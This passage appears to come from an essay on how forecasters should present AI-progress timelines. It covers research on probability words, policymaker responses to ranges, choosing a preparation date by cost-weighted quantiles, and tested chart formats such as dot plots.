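Words alone also communicate probabilities badly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines the probability terms in its reports, so that "very likely" means at least 90%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant in sentences using these terms. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the definitions were, even when they could consult the IPCC's table of terms. Putting the numerical range beside the word in the sentence brought the answers closer to the definitions. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

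The evidence about policymakers is very thin. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked negotiators and other policymakers to forecast global temperature in 2100, showed them the range from climate models and let them revise. The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but they revised their forecasts more if they also saw each model's individual estimate. Business students who did the same exercise followed the models more closely, and seeing the individual estimates made no difference to them. The way a display affects students may therefore not predict how it affects officials, or vice versa.

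In an experiment at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers and researchers the results of aid programmes with confidence intervals. Participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, so an imprecise result changed their views nearly as much as a precise one.

Neither experiment was about AI or the date of an event. Nobody appears to have tested how officials read ranges for AI progress. The cases of von der Leyen and Krishnan show what officials said, but not what they would have said if they had seen a range.

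### The case for a single number

A summary that includes several numbers will lose some of them as people repeat it. AI Impacts concedes that readers will remember one headline result whatever the survey team prefers. It recommends choosing that result deliberately, and prefers that it include two dates rather than one.

People also like precise answers. In 1995 experiments by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a much wider one that contained it. An adviser who says "2030" may well be more persuasive than one who says "between 2048 and 2103". This preference explains why single numbers spread, but it isn't evidence that they are more useful.

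Kokotajlo and colleagues offer a better argument, which is that concrete predictions make it possible to find out years later who was right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work out a specific hypothesis in detail, even an unlikely one. Because *AI 2027* gave dates and quantities for 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues could measure how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, which a range like "2026 to after 2050" would not have allowed.

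The scenario could be graded because it included a series of checkpoints. Its final date drew the headlines but contributed almost nothing to the grading. A forecaster can attach ranges to checkpoints too. For example, a forecast can include 80% ranges for next year's time horizon, AI company revenue and several benchmark scores, all of which can be graded within months.

Single numbers can also make accountability worse, because readers judge them by the wrong standard. In the month of the 2016 Brexit referendum, superforecasters gave Leave a 23% chance of winning, and the BBC later noted that they hadn't accurately predicted the result. Events with a 23% chance happen nearly one time in four, so the result was weak evidence about the forecasters' skill. Median dates have the same problem, since calibrated medians are too early half the time and too late the other half.

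What a minister should do about AI this year depends on how much harm would result from being wrong in each direction, which a median leaves out. This is a response to the remaining objection that honest ranges, such as 2048 to 2103, seem too wide to act on.

### Choosing a date to prepare for

Suppose a government wants new welfare rules in place before machines can do every job. Each year of being late costs four times as much as each year of being ready too early. Let F be the probability that full automation arrives before the rules are ready. Delaying the rules by a short time saves one unit of cost per year if automation hasn't yet arrived, which has probability 1 − F, and adds four units per year if it has, which has probability F. The delay is worth it only while

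1 − F > 4F

that is, while F is below 20%. The government should therefore be ready by the 20% quantile. In general, if a year late costs k times as much as a year early, the right date is the quantile at 1/(1 + k).

The combined forecast that AI Impacts computed from the 2023 survey gives these dates:

| Cost of a year late | Quantile | Be ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Four times a year early | 20% | 2048 |
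| The same as a year early | 50% | 2073 |
| A quarter of a year early | 80% | 2103 |

If a government with the first set of costs prepared for the median, it would be ready 25 years later than it should be. The expected cost of that delay is 4F − (1 − F), or 5F − 1, summed over the 25 years. If F rises steadily from 20% to 50%, it averages 35%, and the total is 25 × 0.75, or about 19, which is the cost of being ready 19 years too early.

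Other readers face different losses from acting too early or too late. A company deciding when to replace an expensive factory with an automated one may lose more by moving too early, and would want a late quantile. Forecasters can't know every reader's losses, so publishing three quantiles serves many more readers than a single number, which suits only those whose losses happen to match it.

Early quantiles also depend less on the wording of the question. In the same reanalysis, the 20% dates for HLMI and FAOL are 20 years apart, while the medians are 63 years apart. A government that must prepare early can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over the medians.

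The calculation assumes the stated quantiles are accurate, but forecasters' ranges have often been too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time, with misses split evenly between the two ends. Outcomes then fall below the stated 10% quantile 20% of the time, so the government should use the forecaster's 10% date if it wants the date with an actual 20% chance. If progress tends to come sooner than forecast, as it has on many AI benchmarks, the government should prepare even earlier.

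The cost of preparing too early or too late is rarely proportional to the number of years. Rules written decades early may be out of date by the time they are needed, and a sudden crisis may do most of its damage in the first year. A government can also prepare in stages, taking cheap steps now, such as collecting data on automated jobs, and leaving expensive ones until the forecast narrows. Each stage then has its own cost ratio and its own quantile of the forecast. If a stage takes five years to complete, work on it has to start five years before the date at its quantile.

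### Tested ways to show a range

The IPCC experiments support pairing words with numbers. AI Impacts' recommended short summary of the survey does this, describing automation as "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Its even shorter version, that experts think automation is most likely to arrive between those years, is weaker because it omits the probabilities, so readers can't tell that the forecast leaves a 40% chance of a date outside the range.

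Drawing a range can cause errors that describing it in words doesn't. Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn gave people 80% ranges for the next day's temperature. When the range was drawn as a graphic, some people took its two ends for the day's high and the night's low. People who read the range in words didn't make this mistake. A shaded band on a chart of AI forecasts can also stand for several things, so chart makers should label it as one person's uncertainty, the spread of opinion or the margin of error of an average.

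In a 2018 experiment, Michael Fernandes and colleagues paid people for good timing in catching a bus, using different displays of its predicted arrival time. People did best with a chart of 50 dots, each standing for one equally likely arrival time. They earned 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Cumulative curves, the kind of chart ESPAI uses, did nearly as well. Ranges in words did worse, and how much they helped depended on which probability the researchers stated. That fits the welfare example, where the right date depends on the planner's costs.

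A dot chart also shows the long right tail, which readers of a plain range tend to miss. With 20 dots, the combined ESPAI forecast would have 4 dots before 2048, 6 between 2048 and 2073, 6 between 2073 and 2103, and 4 after that. The last 4 would be spread over centuries or placed in a separate box marked "much later or never". A minister whose decision depends on the 20% quantile could find it by counting 4 dots from the left.

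Bosetti's result with the climate negotiators suggests showing individual forecasts next to the combined one. For the LEAP panel, that could mean a faint line for each expert behind the pooled distribution, so that an official can see both that the experts disagree and that each is unsure. Nobody appears to have tested any of these displays with AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute could do so cheaply by showing different readers the same result as a median, a range or a dot chart, and asking each reader for the probability that the milestone arrives by 2035.
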